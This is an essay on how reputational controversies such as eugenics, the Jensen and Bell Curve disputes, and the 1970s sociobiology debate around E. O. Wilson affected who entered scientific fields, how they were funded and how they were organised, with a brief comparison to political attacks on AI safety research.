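# How Reputational Controversies Have Shaped Scientific Fields

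## The question, the three main cases and the kinds of evidence

A scientific field's reputation depends on more than its results. A field is a group of researchers who share questions, journals, societies, funders and a way of training newcomers, but outsiders may know it mainly by the politics it seems to serve or the people who have spoken in its name. Genetics has had such a reputation because of eugenics, the movement to improve human populations by controlling who has children. In 2025 and 2026, the US administration and critics on several sides attacked AI safety, the research and policy work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems.

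A political association may damage a field's public image without affecting its research. Or it may change the field's course, in which case the effects should appear in who enters the field, who funds it, what its members study and how they organise themselves. These four outcomes can change independently. A notorious field can attract ambitious newcomers while its grants shrink, and a society can split without anyone giving up a research topic.

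### Four terms

A reputational controversy is a public dispute in which people judge a field by its political, moral or personal associations as well as by its findings. One example is the dispute over *The Bell Curve* (1994). In that book, the psychologist Richard Herrnstein and the policy analyst Charles Murray argued that inherited differences in intelligence explain most of the US class structure and much of the gap in success between racial groups. They drew on behavioural genetics, the study of how genetic differences relate to differences in behaviour. The sociologist Aaron Panofsky recounts in *Can Behavior Genetics Free Itself from Racial Supremacy* (2019) that commentators then asked whether the whole field was "racist science" and a first step towards reviving Nazi eugenics. Others said that the science was too flawed to guide policy. People made the two complaints at the same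 time, as is typical, so their effects are hard to separate.

Stigma by association is a loss of standing caused by a link to a discredited person, group or idea, regardless of one's own conduct. The sociologist Erving Goffman noticed in *Stigma and Social Identity* (1963) that disgrace spreads to people close to the person who bears it, and called this a courtesy stigma. For example, a fruit fly researcher told Panofsky (2011, *Field Analysis and Interdisciplinary Science*) that other people had cited her work on mating in flies to support the claim that racial mixing reduces fertility. She said that colleagues who argued for genetic racial differences in intelligence were "spreading disrepute over the subject".

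Boundary work is scientists' effort to define who and what counts as part of their science. Philosophers had long argued over where science ends, and Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, treated the question as a practical problem for scientists. Those who succeed in drawing the line gain authority and careers, deny both to people they call pseudoscientists, and protect their research from political interference. Gieryn's later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, examines cold fusion among other disputes and finds no stable criterion for separating science from everything else. If so, members of a field under attack have to persuade people that their work is science, because they cannot point to a rule that settles the matter.

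Self-censorship means that scientists change or drop research, or change its wording, to avoid controversy without being ordered to. One animal researcher Panofsky interviewed works on genes that affect memory and deliberately never calls them genes for intelligence or IQ. That research went ahead, but projects that scientists drop altogether are harder to find because they leave no paper.

### The three cases in outline

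The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, other American states and several European countries followed, and Nazi Germany enacted its own law in 1933. After the war, human genetics (here including medical genetics) had to establish itself despite its association with this history. Its American society was founded in 1948, and various eugenics organisations and journals later changed their names. Human geneticists have long tried to improve the reputation of their work by distancing it from eugenics, and Panofsky traces part of their wariness about behavioural research to that effort.

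Behavioural genetics formed in the 1950s and 1960s among people who knew this history well. In the Science History Institute's *Losing the Genetic Lottery*, Panofsky describes a postwar movement trying to recover genetics from the Nazis' legacy, and many of its early members were suspicious of strong claims about heredity. In 1969 Arthur Jensen, a psychologist at Berkeley, published an article arguing that the IQ gap between black and white populations had genetic causes and that educators could do little to reduce it. New Scientist's *Reaping the whirlwind of Nazi eugenics* (2014), a review of Panofsky's book *Misbehaving Science*, dates the end of the field's golden age to that article. *The Bell Curve* revived the dispute in 1994. A year later Glayde Whitney, president of the Behavior Genetics Association, used the presidential address to call for research into the genetic roots of racial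 differences in behaviour. Several listeners walked out, and two board members resigned when the association would not censure Whitney.

Sociobiology, the study of the biological basis of social behaviour in animals and humans, became known as a discipline through Edward O. Wilson's *Sociobiology: The New Synthesis* (1975), although the word is older. Most of the book concerns animals, but the bitter dispute that followed arose chiefly from the opening and closing chapters, where Wilson extended the approach to people. He developed the human side of sociobiology in *On Human Nature* (1978), and in 1985 the philosopher Philip Kitcher named that side "pop sociobiology" to distinguish it from the animal work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sociobiology*, most scientists who studied animals in this way adopted other terms during and after the controversy, most commonly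 "behavioral ecology". Research on humans continued in several successor fields, including evolutionary psychology, which studies the mental mechanisms that natural selection may have produced.

### Slowed, or reshaped?

Geoffrey Miller, a professor of evolutionary psychology, believes that stigma did these sciences great harm. In May 2023 he posted an essay, "A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI development", on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. When a reader asked whether stigma had ever held back a technology, Miller gave examples from science instead. He said activists on the left had radically slowed behavioural genetics, evolutionary psychology, intelligence research and the study of sex differences. He said they had deterred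 students and researchers from joining these fields, cut off government money, kept the work out of leading journals and publishing houses, and limited its influence on policy.

That is a claim about size as well as direction, and Miller gave no numbers in his reply. He belongs to one of the fields on the list, so he knows it from the inside but also has a stake in how people tell its history. Another reader thought the analogy with AI was poor. This reader wrote that behavioural genetics was a niche subject with little funding, and that even so, the campaign against it had produced nothing like the ostracism Miller expected for AI researchers. In his essay, Miller also describes researchers in the controversial fields as self-selected for disagreeableness and intellectual courage. If that is right, stigma changed the kind of people who joined, which is a different effect from reducing how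 many joined.

Panofsky started from a different puzzle. Science is supposed to settle its controversies or abandon them, but he told Public Seminar in *What to Do About Racial Supremacy in Behavior Genetics* (2019) that those around behavioural genetics had persisted in similar form for about sixty years, and the field had survived. Its members had productive careers throughout. In an interview with UCLA Luskin, *Aaron Panofsky Explores Controversies in “Misbehaving Science”*, he argued that the Jensen affair turned a cooperative space shared by many disciplines into an "archipelago" of groups that distrusted one another. On this view, the controversy reshaped the field in ways that benefited some of its members.

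The psychologists did best. Behavioural genetics remained contentious within psychology, and Panofsky found that this was a steady resource, because each critique could prompt new publications and grant applications. A few molecular geneticists sought the attention. Dean Hamer, bored after years of cancer research, turned to the genetics of sexual orientation, became famous for the 1993 "gay gene" study and later wrote popular books. *Review of Misbehaving Science*, in Medical Anthropology Quarterly, also highlights Panofsky's finding that some behaviour geneticists made careers by being deliberately provocative. Researchers who worked on mice and flies gained the least recognition elsewhere.

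The pattern Panofsky found is nearly the reverse of what we would expect from the simplest version of Miller's claim. If stigma depended on how close a scientist's work came to a forbidden subject, it should have affected psychologists most, since their work was closest to race and IQ, and fly laboratories least.

Still, the two accounts are closer than they sound. New Scientist summarises Panofsky's book as describing a field with low status and limited funding, which Miller would hardly dispute. Panofsky's 2011 article expressly does not try to quantify recognition or look closely at how it relates to material resources. It can therefore show that psychologists made use of controversy, but not that they ended up with more money, students or influence than they would have had in a quieter field. The two men disagree about that comparison, but neither has made it.

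### The missing comparison

The effect of a controversy is the difference between what happened to a field and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe how behavioural genetics would have developed if Jensen had not written his 1969 article, so every estimate must use something else as a comparison. Several ordinary causes can also produce the same decline that stigma would.

Human geneticists, for example, were reluctant to study behaviour. Panofsky cites a 2002 survey of studies linking particular genes to particular traits. Of 166 links that more than one publication had reported, only 20 concerned behaviour, and all 20 involved psychiatric disorders rather than the normal range of intelligence or personality. Geneticists may have avoided the subject because they were afraid of it or because they found it technically unattractive, as some did. Behavioural traits are harder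 to define than diabetes or high blood pressure, and the physiology that might connect a gene to a behaviour was mostly unknown. Panofsky gives both reasons, but we cannot tell from the survey how much each mattered.

Psychiatric genetics shows that a specialty can gain and lose standing largely for reasons other than scandal. It gained standing in the 1970s as psychiatry turned towards biology, then lost some in the mid-1980s as attention moved to drug development. Its researchers next focused heavily on finding individual genes for mental illness and announced several for bipolar disorder, but other laboratories failed to replicate them. In Panofsky's account, most of this history is explained by fashion and disappointing results. Someone who knew only about the loss of prestige might wrongly suspect a scandal.

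A fall in grants to a controversial field is also hard to interpret without figures for comparable fields. In a hypothetical case, grants to the controversial field fall by 30 per cent over a decade, while grants to comparable fields fall by 20 per cent. Most of the loss then reflects a general decline in funding, leaving only about ten percentage points to be explained by the controversy and anything else that set the field apart.

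A comparison field would help, but good ones are scarce. Panofsky suggested neuroscience to UCLA Luskin, since it also ties behaviour to biology and has resisted politicisation much more successfully. That is decent evidence that subject matter alone does not make permanent controversy inevitable. It is weaker evidence about how much controversy harms a field, because neuroscience also has departments in hundreds of universities that train and hire its students, and behavioural genetics has nothing comparable.

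Weak methods may be a result of controversy as well as a cause of it. According to Panofsky's book, as quoted in New Scientist, behaviour geneticists after 1969 found it hard to tell constructive criticism from attack and grew less willing to criticise one another. A historian who compares behavioural genetics only with fields whose methods were equally poor would therefore rule out poor methods as a rival explanation, but might also exclude some of the damage that the controversy caused.

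### Stronger and weaker evidence

Recollection is the most plentiful kind of evidence and the least reliable. Panofsky's 2011 article draws on interviews with thirty-six behaviour geneticists, critics and commentators, along with publications, archives and fieldwork at meetings. Interviews can reveal motives that nobody wrote down. But they take place years after the event, with people who have had time to revise their account of their reasons, and they usually leave out students who considered joining the field but went elsewhere.

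Archives are better evidence of the order of events and of people's reasons, because letters and minutes were written before anyone knew the outcome. But they can mislead when used alone. After *The Bell Curve*, fifty-two researchers signed a statement in the Wall Street Journal that left room for a genetic explanation of racial gaps in IQ, and readers inside and outside the field took it as an endorsement of the book. One signatory, a leading figure in the field, later told Panofsky in an interview that genetic tools could not settle the matter at all, so the statement and the interview each give only part of that person's position.

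Surveys can show how common an experience is, which a few striking interviews cannot. But they depend on what people are willing to say about themselves, and a scientist who blames politics for a rejected grant may be wrong about the cause. Counts of papers, grants or office-holders don't rely on self-reports. Of the Behavior Genetics Association's 39 elected presidents up to the time of Panofsky's study, 18 were psychologists and 11 worked on animals. These figures show what kinds of researchers led the association, but they don't explain why those researchers were elected.

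The best evidence comes from natural experiments, in which an event outside the researchers' control affects one group but not another much like it. If a politician denounces certain grants by name, for example, one can compare the careers of those grant-holders with those of colleagues who had the same funder and similar records but were not named. Fashion and general budgets should affect both groups about equally, so a gap that opens after the denunciation is probably due to it. The method suits sudden, narrow shocks but is of little use for something like eugenics, which affected all of human genetics for decades and left no unaffected group to compare.

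## How sociobiology acquired a political reputation

Sociobiology allows a comparison that eugenics does not, because Wilson's book covered both animals and people under one name, and only the part about people caused much political trouble. The dispute also left letters, minutes and eyewitness reports, so we can trace how sociobiology acquired its political meaning.

### The book and its first readers

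Wilson was a Harvard zoologist and an authority on ants. His earlier book *The Insect Societies* (1971) ended by proposing a unified "sociobiology", but he suspected that only entomologists would notice unless he included vertebrates. He told Kuhle (2015), in *The Social Construction of Evolutionary Biology*, that he sent "humble letters" to people who studied vertebrate behaviour, expecting ridicule, but they sent him a great many reprints.

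The word "sociobiology" was once uncontroversial. Levallois (2017) traces its postwar use to a 1946 conference at Bar Harbor, Maine, where the geneticist J. Paul Scott wanted to bring field naturalists and laboratory scientists together. The Rockefeller Foundation had sponsored the meeting to launch a project on the genetic basis of intelligence, but the participants steered it towards animal societies. For years afterwards, American ecologists and zoologists held sessions on "Animal Behavior and Sociobiology" at their joint annual meetings.

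Wilson's book reported substantial new work on animals. Biologists had long wondered how natural selection could favour altruism, such as a bird's alarm call, which helps the flock but endangers the caller. In the 1960s William Hamilton showed that genes for such behaviour can spread because the caller's relatives are likely to carry them too. They spread when the benefit to a relative, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the loss to the caller. Full siblings share half their genes by descent, so a bird that dies giving the call must save more than two siblings for the genes to spread. Robert Trivers and John Maynard Smith extended this reasoning, and Wilson gathered the results from across the animal kingdom.

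In the last of the 27 chapters of *Sociobiology*, Edward O. Wilson turned to people. He proposed looking at them "as though we were zoologists from another planet", and wrote that from that distance the humanities and social sciences "shrink to specialized branches of biology". He suggested that sex roles, aggression, moral feeling and religion might all have some genetic basis. He also asked whether social classes differ genetically, and found little evidence that they do.

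Wilson said little about race. The sociologist Segerstråle (2000), in *Politics by Scientific Means and Science by Political Means*, calls him "extremely careful" about both race and IQ. The historians Mark Borrello and David Sepkoski are more critical. In *Ideology as Biology* (The New York Review of Books, 2022), they quote a passage from the final chapter about "marked racial differences" in posture, muscular tone and emotional response that training could not explain. Wilson and his critics also disagreed about how many chapters concerned humans. Wilson counted one, plus scattered paragraphs, while his critics counted two, because the opening chapter was titled "The Morality of the Gene".

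The first reactions were friendly, and nobody had yet given the book a political label, at least in print. On 28 May 1975 the science journalist Boyce Rensberger announced it on the front page of the New York Times. He wrote that much of human social behaviour might be as much a product of evolution as the hand or the brain, and predicted that the last chapter would cause controversy. Harvard University Press advertised the book heavily. In The Harvard Crimson's *Treading Softly*, a Newsweek columnist later described his own July piece as "generally laudatory" but with a warning that the subject was delicate. In *AAAS*, Beckwith and Lange (1978), two of Wilson's fiercest opponents, remembered the initial response as "universally positive".

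### The letter, the study group and the protests

That changed on 13 November 1975, when the New York Review of Books printed a letter from sixteen people in the Boston area. The signatories included the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin, both from Wilson's department, as well as other professors, several doctors, a schoolteacher and a premedical student. The letter, *Against "Sociobiology"* (Allen, Beckwith and colleagues, 1975), placed Wilson in a "long parade of biological determinists" whose work had excused social institutions from blame for social problems. The signatories wrote that earlier theories of this type had provided a basis for American sterilisation and immigration laws and for the policies that led to the gas chambers.

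Wilson's answer, *For Sociobiology*, appeared in The New York Review of Books on 11 December. He called the Nazi comparison "ugly, irresponsible, and totally false" and complained of doctored quotation. The letter had placed his sentence "The very opposite could be true" directly after a passage about culture replacing genes, but in the original, fourteen lines separated the two and the sentence was about a smaller technical point. He also pointed to his October article in the New York Times Magazine, where he had warned readers against the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of concluding that what is natural is right. Two of the signatories worked in his building, and he had learned of the letter three days before it appeared. Within days, the student newspaper published *Wilson Responds*, in which Lanksy (1975) reported his complaint of "distortions" and "false statements".

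The letter-writers became the Sociobiology Study Group, part of Science for the People, a radical scientists' organisation that grew out of opposition to the Vietnam War. Jumonville (2002) examined the group's minutes in *The Cultural Politics of the Sociobiology Debate*. The group met on alternate Tuesday evenings in members' houses and lasted eleven years. Between June 1976 and March 1980, the minutes record Jon Beckwith, a microbiologist at Harvard Medical School, and Joseph Alper, a chemist, at 53 meetings each. Lewontin and Gould, with whom the public identified the group, attended only eleven and six respectively, and neither came after May 1977.

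Meanwhile, the charge grew harsher as others took it up. In December 1975 Lewontin told The Harvard Crimson that sociobiology "is not a racist doctrine", though he added that any genetic determinism could feed racist beliefs. The Committee Against Racism, a separate activist group, ignored the distinction. Its student members called the book "dangerously racist" in leaflets that cited the study group as their authority. The committee repeated the phrase in a Crimson article, while granting that Wilson said nothing explicit about race.

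The dispute reached the American Anthropological Association in 1976. According to Scientific American's *Margaret Mead's bashers owe her an apology*, some members proposed publicly condemning Wilson's book, and the proposal failed after the anthropologist Margaret Mead called it "book burning". Another column in the same magazine, *Is "Sociobiologist" Napoleon Chagnon Really a Disciple of Margaret Mead?*, says Mead objected to attempts to ban a conference session on sociobiology. The two accounts differ on what the members wanted to do, but in both, Mead defended open discussion even though she did not favor genetic explanations.

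The most famous incident took place in February 1978, at a two-day symposium on sociobiology held by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) in Washington. Beckwith and Lange attended and described it from the critics' side. About six of the roughly twenty speakers attacked sociobiology directly, and the mood was against Wilson. Just before he spoke, ten to fifteen members of the Committee Against Racism marched onto the stage, chanted that they charged him with genocide, and poured water over his head. Much of the audience then gave Wilson a standing ovation. After his talk, a member of the study group stood up to dissociate the group from the protest. Beckwith and Lange complained that the incident had won Wilson some respect and that the press wrote about little else.

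In a little over two years, the accusation had gone from determinism to racism to genocide. The study group did not make the charges of racism or genocide, although its mention of gas chambers had made them easier to make. The association had not faded by 1980, when a speaker from the committee, invited by Wilson's course, told the class that Wilson was bolstering the Ku Klux Klan and Britain's National Front. The Harvard Crimson's *Protestor Labels Theories 'Racist' Before Science B-15* (1980) records that the students hissed and jeered. The Crimson's *Group Pickets Wilson Lecture* reports that more than thirty demonstrators stood outside a later public lecture while the audience overflowed two halls.

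### The critics' argument and the replies

Each side published its fullest case in the journal *BioScience* in March 1976. The Sociobiology Study Group's paper was *Another Biological Determinism*, and Wilson's (1976) was *Academic Vigilantism and the Political Significance of Sociobiology*. The group's argument has three premises, and some are better supported than others.

The critics began with genetic determinism, which they defined as the claim that human societies are as they are because of human biology. If that were so, reform would be either impossible or "unnatural". They said there was no direct evidence for a genetic basis of human social forms, and that Wilson wrote about genes for spite or conformity as if someone had found them. As a test, they pointed to Islam, which rose to great power after the seventh century and declined after the thirteenth. They argued that this cycle,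 which took fewer than thirty generations, was far too fast for natural selection to have caused it.

Wilson replied that no sociobiologist he knew would explain such a change genetically, and that his book had used similar examples to make the same point. When he spoke of genes for a behaviour, he meant that many genes influence it. His evidence was largely comparative. He argued that nobody could raise human children to live in the social patterns of lemurs or gibbons, so some of the difference must be genetic. He put himself closer to the environmental end than the genetic end in explaining why human behaviour varies.

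The critics overreached when they called sociobiologists strict determinists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the philosopher Philip Kitcher, himself a harsh critic of human sociobiology, faulted Gould and the study group for this. But the charge had some basis. Wilson proposed a "multiplier effect", by which small genetic differences between populations could produce large cultural ones, and the group objected that this would let him attribute any cultural difference to genes. Maynard Smith, who was not opposed to sociobiology, later helped cast doubt on whether the effect works. And in *On Human Nature* (1978) Wilson wrote that attempts to change heritable behaviour usually fail or cause misery, which is close to what the critics had said he believed.

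The second premise was that sociobiologists tell untested stories about adaptation. They attribute selfishness to ordinary selection, help for relatives to kin selection, and help for strangers to reciprocal altruism, in which helpers benefit because others return the favour. Homosexuality seems hard to explain this way because it should reduce the number of offspring, but Wilson suggested that homosexual members of early societies might have helped to raise their relatives' children. The group concluded that "nothing is explained because everything is explained".

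Wilson answered that he and Trivers had compared competing hypotheses, including the hypothesis that a trait is not an adaptation, and that biologists had tested many of the animal theories with measurements. He described the human chapter as "a beginning rather than a conclusion". That is a fair defence of speculation, but in making it he conceded most of the criticism of his work on humans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Wilson did not try to test his human hypotheses.

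Third, the critics pointed to the political record. They cited Herbert Spencer, who in 1851 presented poverty and starvation as nature's way of cleansing society, and the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, who in Germany in 1940 called for the "extermination" of people he considered degenerate. They said theories like Wilson's serve to justify existing institutions, whatever their authors intend. Wilson called this the "Fallacy of the Political Consequent", the assumption that each biological theory brings a particular politics with it. The linguist Noam Chomsky, himself on the left, had argued that the belief that people have no fixed nature is just as useful to tyrants, because it implies that whoever controls people can shape them.

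The historical examples are real, and Wilson did not dispute them. They show that people have used biological theories in this way before, but not that people would use this one. The examples also have no bearing on whether the theory is true. The critics did not keep strictly to their own principle, since they discussed motive in their 1975 letter, writing that Wilson's work showed how hard it is to separate science from the "personal and social class prejudice" of the researcher.

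Kitcher showed that critics could make the scientific objections without the political one. His 1985 critique of "pop sociobiology" faulted it for weak evidence and for neglecting learning and culture. Some sociobiologists had similar doubts much earlier. George Barlow, who considered himself a sociobiologist and helped organise the 1978 symposium, wrote in its official abstract that most biologists thought Wilson had taken "all too much license" with people.

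### Why each side believed it was defending science

Segerstråle interviewed many of the participants and concluded that both camps were sincere about science but had learned different ways of doing it. Sociobiologists built models with hypothetical genes and expected experimenters to fill in the details later, which was normal practice in their field. Many of their opponents came from experimental laboratories, where a gene was something one could identify. Beckwith, the study group's most active member, ran the laboratory that first isolated a gene, in 1969. Someone with that training would consider it bad science to invoke a "conformer gene" that nobody had identified.

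Wilson and his critics also disagreed about what scientists owe the public. Segerstråle calls most scientists "planters", who try to produce new knowledge and trust ordinary research to remove errors. The critics were "weeders", who felt a duty to remove bad science before it did harm, even in fields far from their own. Lewontin told the Harvard Gazette in November 1975 that research on the genetic control of behaviour was bound to produce a pseudoscience, because ignorance about human nature was so great and the powerful were so eager for excuses. Anyone who accepted this would think it irresponsible to wait for peer review to correct the errors. Wilson did not accept it, and thought his colleagues were judging a scientific book by its politics.

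Each camp was sure that it had the science right, so it blamed the other's errors on politics. The critics decided that Wilson had put 500 pages about animals between his chapters on humans as camouflage, and Wilson came to see his critics as Marxists defending a blank slate. Bert Hölldobler, who wrote several books with Wilson, recalled in Skeptic (2022) that Lewontin once came to his office and told him that this was a political battle in which all means were justified, though Hölldobler was a friend of Wilson's and was describing the conversation more than forty years later.

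Segerstråle suggests that the politics may have served a scientific purpose. Gould and Lewontin thought biologists were far too ready to assume that every trait is an adaptation, and their colleagues would not listen. In their 1979 paper "The Spandrels of San Marco", they argued that many biological traits are by-products, like spandrels, the triangular spaces that appear wherever arches support a dome. At a Science for the People meeting in 1984, Gould said, "We opened up the debate by taking a strong position", and explained that scientists keep quiet until contrary opinions have some legitimacy.

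Gould said this nine years after the letter, when hindsight made it easy to see a plan in what had happened, so it is modest evidence about 1975. Jumonville's attendance figures limit the theory further, since the people who kept the study group going were chemists, physicists and molecular biologists with nothing to gain from a dispute about adaptation. Segerstråle herself says that most of them had no such agenda, and that Gould and Lewontin shared their outrage.

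Wilson also had moral ambitions, which made his position harder to defend. He warned against deriving values from nature, but he also hoped that biology would provide "a genetically accurate and therefore completely fair code of ethics" to replace the teachings of theologians. Segerstråle thinks his main target was religion, which he had left after a Southern Baptist upbringing. His critics read the same passages as a defence of the social order. Since he had said that biology would one day ground ethics, he could hardly expect them to treat sociobiology as only zoology.

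### The far right and the Rushton letters

Accusations that the far right used sociobiology are easier to find than documented cases. Three of its opponents, study group members Egelman, Beckwith and Alper, argued in a letter to The Harvard Crimson that people in Europe were vigorously applying it to justify "reactionary social measures". The conservative magazine Chronicles, however, reported that American conservatives, especially Christians, distrusted sociobiology as the work of materialists and atheists.

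The best-documented use of Wilson's work is by writers who believed in innate racial differences in ability. In 2005 the psychologists J. Philippe Rushton and Arthur Jensen published an article attributing much of the racial gap in IQ to genes and urging an end to affirmative action. Rushton by then also ran the Pioneer Fund, founded in 1937 to promote eugenics. Borrello and Sepkoski point out that the article closes with a quotation from Wilson's *On Human Nature*. The quotation shows that such writers found Wilson useful as an authority, but not how much they owed to his ideas, since Jensen had published his argument about race and IQ six years before *Sociobiology*.

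In February 2022, weeks after Wilson's death, two pairs of researchers independently published letters from his papers in the Library of Congress. The letters showed that he had been closer to Rushton than was publicly known. Farina and Gibbons (2022), in *The Last Refuge of Scoundrels*, found that in 1986 Wilson had sponsored a paper by Rushton on altruism and mate choice in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, accepting it after one favourable and one "very unfavorable" review. A year later Rushton asked him to sponsor a paper on race. Wilson refused, saying that it would be "counterproductive for both of us" and that Gould and Lewontin would use any excuse to call him a racist again.

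Wilson privately supported Rushton's paper on race. It relied on a model that Wilson had developed with the ecologist Robert MacArthur, which distinguishes species that produce many offspring and invest little in each from species that produce few and invest a lot. Rushton claimed that human races differ in the same way and that this explained gaps in IQ. As a referee for the journal Ethology and Sociobiology, Wilson called the paper "brilliant" and "the first coherent theory of human racial variation" in behaviour and reproductive physiology. Another referee pointed out that the model concerned differences between species and did not apply to human groups, and the journal rejected the paper. In 1990, when Rushton was appealing against a poor rating from his university, Wilson wrote to the appeals committee that the work was sound and that he had avoided the subject himself "out of fear".

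Wilson's defenders offered two explanations. In *More accusations that E. O. Wilson was a racist* (2022), published on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, Gregory Mayer called the findings "small beer" and argued that Wilson was mainly protecting Rushton's academic freedom. Hölldobler called the referee's report a "serious misjudgment" by a man who saw Rushton as a victim of the same treatment he had received. Academic freedom may explain the letters to the university, but not a confidential report that praised the science. Hölldobler also suggested that Wilson had not read closely, which is possible but would be odd for someone reviewing the use of his own model.

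The letters date from a decade after the quarrel of 1975, so they cannot show that Wilson wrote *Sociobiology* with a racial message in mind, and the arguments about determinism and adaptation do not depend on them. Segerstråle told Undark (*New Evidence Revives Old Questions About E.O. Wilson and Race*, 2022) that she stood by her analysis of both camps. But the letters undermine the common belief that racists had merely twisted Wilson's ideas against his wishes, because they show that by the late 1980s he was privately encouraging one of them. The biologist Terry McGlynn described having absorbed that belief over decades.

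The controversy may have helped bring this about. Borrello and Sepkoski suggest that people who feel unfairly attacked drift towards those who tell them they are brave. If so, the accusation of 1975 became truer partly because people had made it. But the controversy also restrained Wilson. The letters show that he declined the sponsorship because of his critics, and Farina and Gibbons wonder whether he would have been bolder without them.

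### Why the association stuck

Sociobiology's political reputation has four possible explanations: the book made claims about humans, eugenics was a recent memory, the critics were eminent and worked in the same building as the author, and the press was interested. The animal chapters allow a rough test, because they had the same author, publisher, title and publicity as the human chapter, and the same critics read them. Yet in 1989 the members of the Animal Behavior Society rated *Sociobiology* the most important book on animal behaviour ever written, ahead of Darwin's. Beckwith and Lange described the talks at the 1978 symposium, apart from those by critics and the few speakers who discussed people, as mostly "rather neutral sounding animal studies". The claims about people therefore made the difference, since press interest and famous opponents were not enough to taint everything in the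 book.

The work on animals probably also benefited from being easier to test. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a study of the jewel wasp, which lays its eggs in the pupae of flies. The first female to reach a pupa produces about 91 per cent daughters, because a few sons are enough to mate with all their sisters. A second female produces many more sons, who can mate with the first wasp's daughters. In 1980 John Werren calculated the best sex ratio for each brood size, and the wasps' actual ratios were quite close. No one could test ideas about religion or spite in people this way, so there were fewer facts to settle arguments about those subjects.

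Comparing the reactions to Wilson's claims about wasps and about people cannot show whether critics were reacting to the human claims themselves or to the memory of eugenics, because the two came together. Eugenicists had sterilised people, so critics could fit his human claims into a familiar story that did not apply to wasps. Jensen's 1969 article had recently brought that story back into the news, and some of Wilson's opponents had already spent years on the IQ dispute when his book appeared.

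Eminent critics and the press seem to have determined how widely the association spread. The Times article provoked the group into forming. Peggy Sastre's *Sociobiology on Trial*, a strongly pro-Wilson essay that draws on Segerstråle's book, adds that Gould and Lewontin approached the Times in June 1975 and were told there was "no controversy yet". By November their own letter had created one, and Gould called again. Sastre gives the story as hearsay, but it fits the rest of the record. Jumonville thinks the idea of a fight inside one Harvard department appealed even to people who had no interest in evolutionary theory. Few of them read Wilson's book, which was very long, and most probably knew it only through what others said.

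The animal researchers did not completely escape the controversy. British zoologists who had been doing such work for years were annoyed that the public identified it with Wilson, and most people in the field came to prefer another name for it. "The Spandrels of San Marco" also criticized animal studies, including one on jealousy in male bluebirds, but that dispute stayed largely scientific. Richard Dawkins replied that biologists assume a trait is adaptive as a way of finding things out, and Maynard Smith replied that they use the assumption to test particular hypotheses. Both made their case in the ordinary literature of evolutionary biology.

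## Who enters and who leaves: human genetics and behavioural genetics

Most of the zoologists who stopped calling themselves sociobiologists continued the same research, so a historian who counted only people using the name would greatly overestimate the loss. Such a count could also miss a real change, because a field can keep its name and its size while a different kind of person comes to work in it, as Miller's remark about disagreeable and courageous researchers implies.

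A hypothetical example shows how large such an effect could be. Suppose that 100 people are thinking of entering a field, and that 90 of them care about its reputation while ten do not. If the field has a good reputation and everyone enters, the indifferent make up 10 per cent of entrants. If the field falls into disrepute and half of the 90 stay away, the same ten make up 18 per cent of the 55 who enter, nearly double their earlier share even though their number has not changed. If notoriety then attracts five more people like them, they make up 15 of 60 entrants, or 25 per cent.

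A historian could find the fall from 100 to 60 in membership lists, but not the rise from one in ten to one in four. That rise could matter more in the long run, because the people who enter a field go on to referee its papers, elect its officers and pick its students. Departures have the same effect if those who mind most leave first.

Indifference to reputation is not a fault in itself. The ten might include people who follow evidence wherever it leads, people who enjoy a fight, and people who already hold the views that got the field into trouble. The arithmetic also leaves out people who enter a disgraced field hoping to repair it, as some did in genetics after the war.

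### Eugenics and the missing geneticists

In May 1961 the geneticist L. C. Dunn gave the presidential address to the American Society of Human Genetics. In the printed version, *Cross currents in the history of human genetics* (1962), he argued that eugenics had kept able geneticists away from work on people. Dunn was well placed to notice this, having taught a whole generation of American geneticists through his students and textbooks, according to the population geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky. But Dunn also gave much of his time to social causes, as Dobzhansky (1978) recalled in *Leslie Clarence Dunn*, and may have been readier than most to see political influence. He also could not count the geneticists who never entered the field.

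Human genetics also had the more ordinary problem that people make poor experimental subjects. A geneticist can choose which flies or mice to mate and see several generations within a year. Nobody could do that with humans, and the alternatives were crude. The English physician Archibald Garrod did report in 1902 that a rare disorder called alkaptonuria runs in families much as Mendel's laws predict, so *Origins of human genetics* goes too far in claiming that none of the discoveries in genetics before 1949 could have come from direct observation of humans. But early investigators spent much of their effort on traits such as height, skin colour and mental ability, and reached wrong conclusions because the inheritance of these traits is more complicated than they assumed. Single-gene disorders seemed too rare to be of medical use. Researchers did not establish the correct number of human chromosomes,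 46, until 1956. A gifted young geneticist in 1930 therefore had good reason to choose flies, even with no opinion on eugenics.

The order of events supports this explanation, at least for the postwar years. The link with eugenics was most shameful just after 1945, so if reputation had been the main obstacle, recruits should have been hardest to find then. Yet human geneticists founded the American Society of Human Genetics in 1948, and able people did move into the field. One was Sheldon Reed, who had worked with Sewall Wright, a founder of population genetics, and who became director of the Dight Institute at the University of Minnesota in 1947. The institute was founded with a bequest from Charles Dight, who had campaigned for compulsory sterilisation and in 1933 had written to Hitler to praise his efforts, as Willoughby, Giannelis and colleagues (2023) recount in *A Century of Behavioral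 Genetics at the University of Minnesota*. Reed took the post despite this history, developed genetic counselling there, and served as the society's president in 1955.

Dunn's claim is more plausible for the decades before the war, though even then eugenics attracted some excellent geneticists, including the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher. Britain's Genetics Society had enough such people among its past presidents that in 2021 it asked outside scholars, most of them historians, to examine its connection to eugenics, which they did in *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*. Eugenics probably drew geneticists who shared its aims to the study of people and led those who found it crude or repugnant to stay with flies.

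If so, both explanations can be true. The lack of methods is enough to explain why human genetics was small before 1950, but not why eugenicists were so prominent in it. If the people most likely to see the weaknesses of existing methods were working on something else, their absence would have delayed better ones.

The same history also brought people into the field. Harper (2017), in *Human genetics in troubled times and places*, points out that several scientists whom the Nazis drove out of Germany, or their children, became major figures in postwar human and medical genetics in Britain and America. They entered the field despite having good reason to detest eugenics.

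### A field founded to avoid trouble

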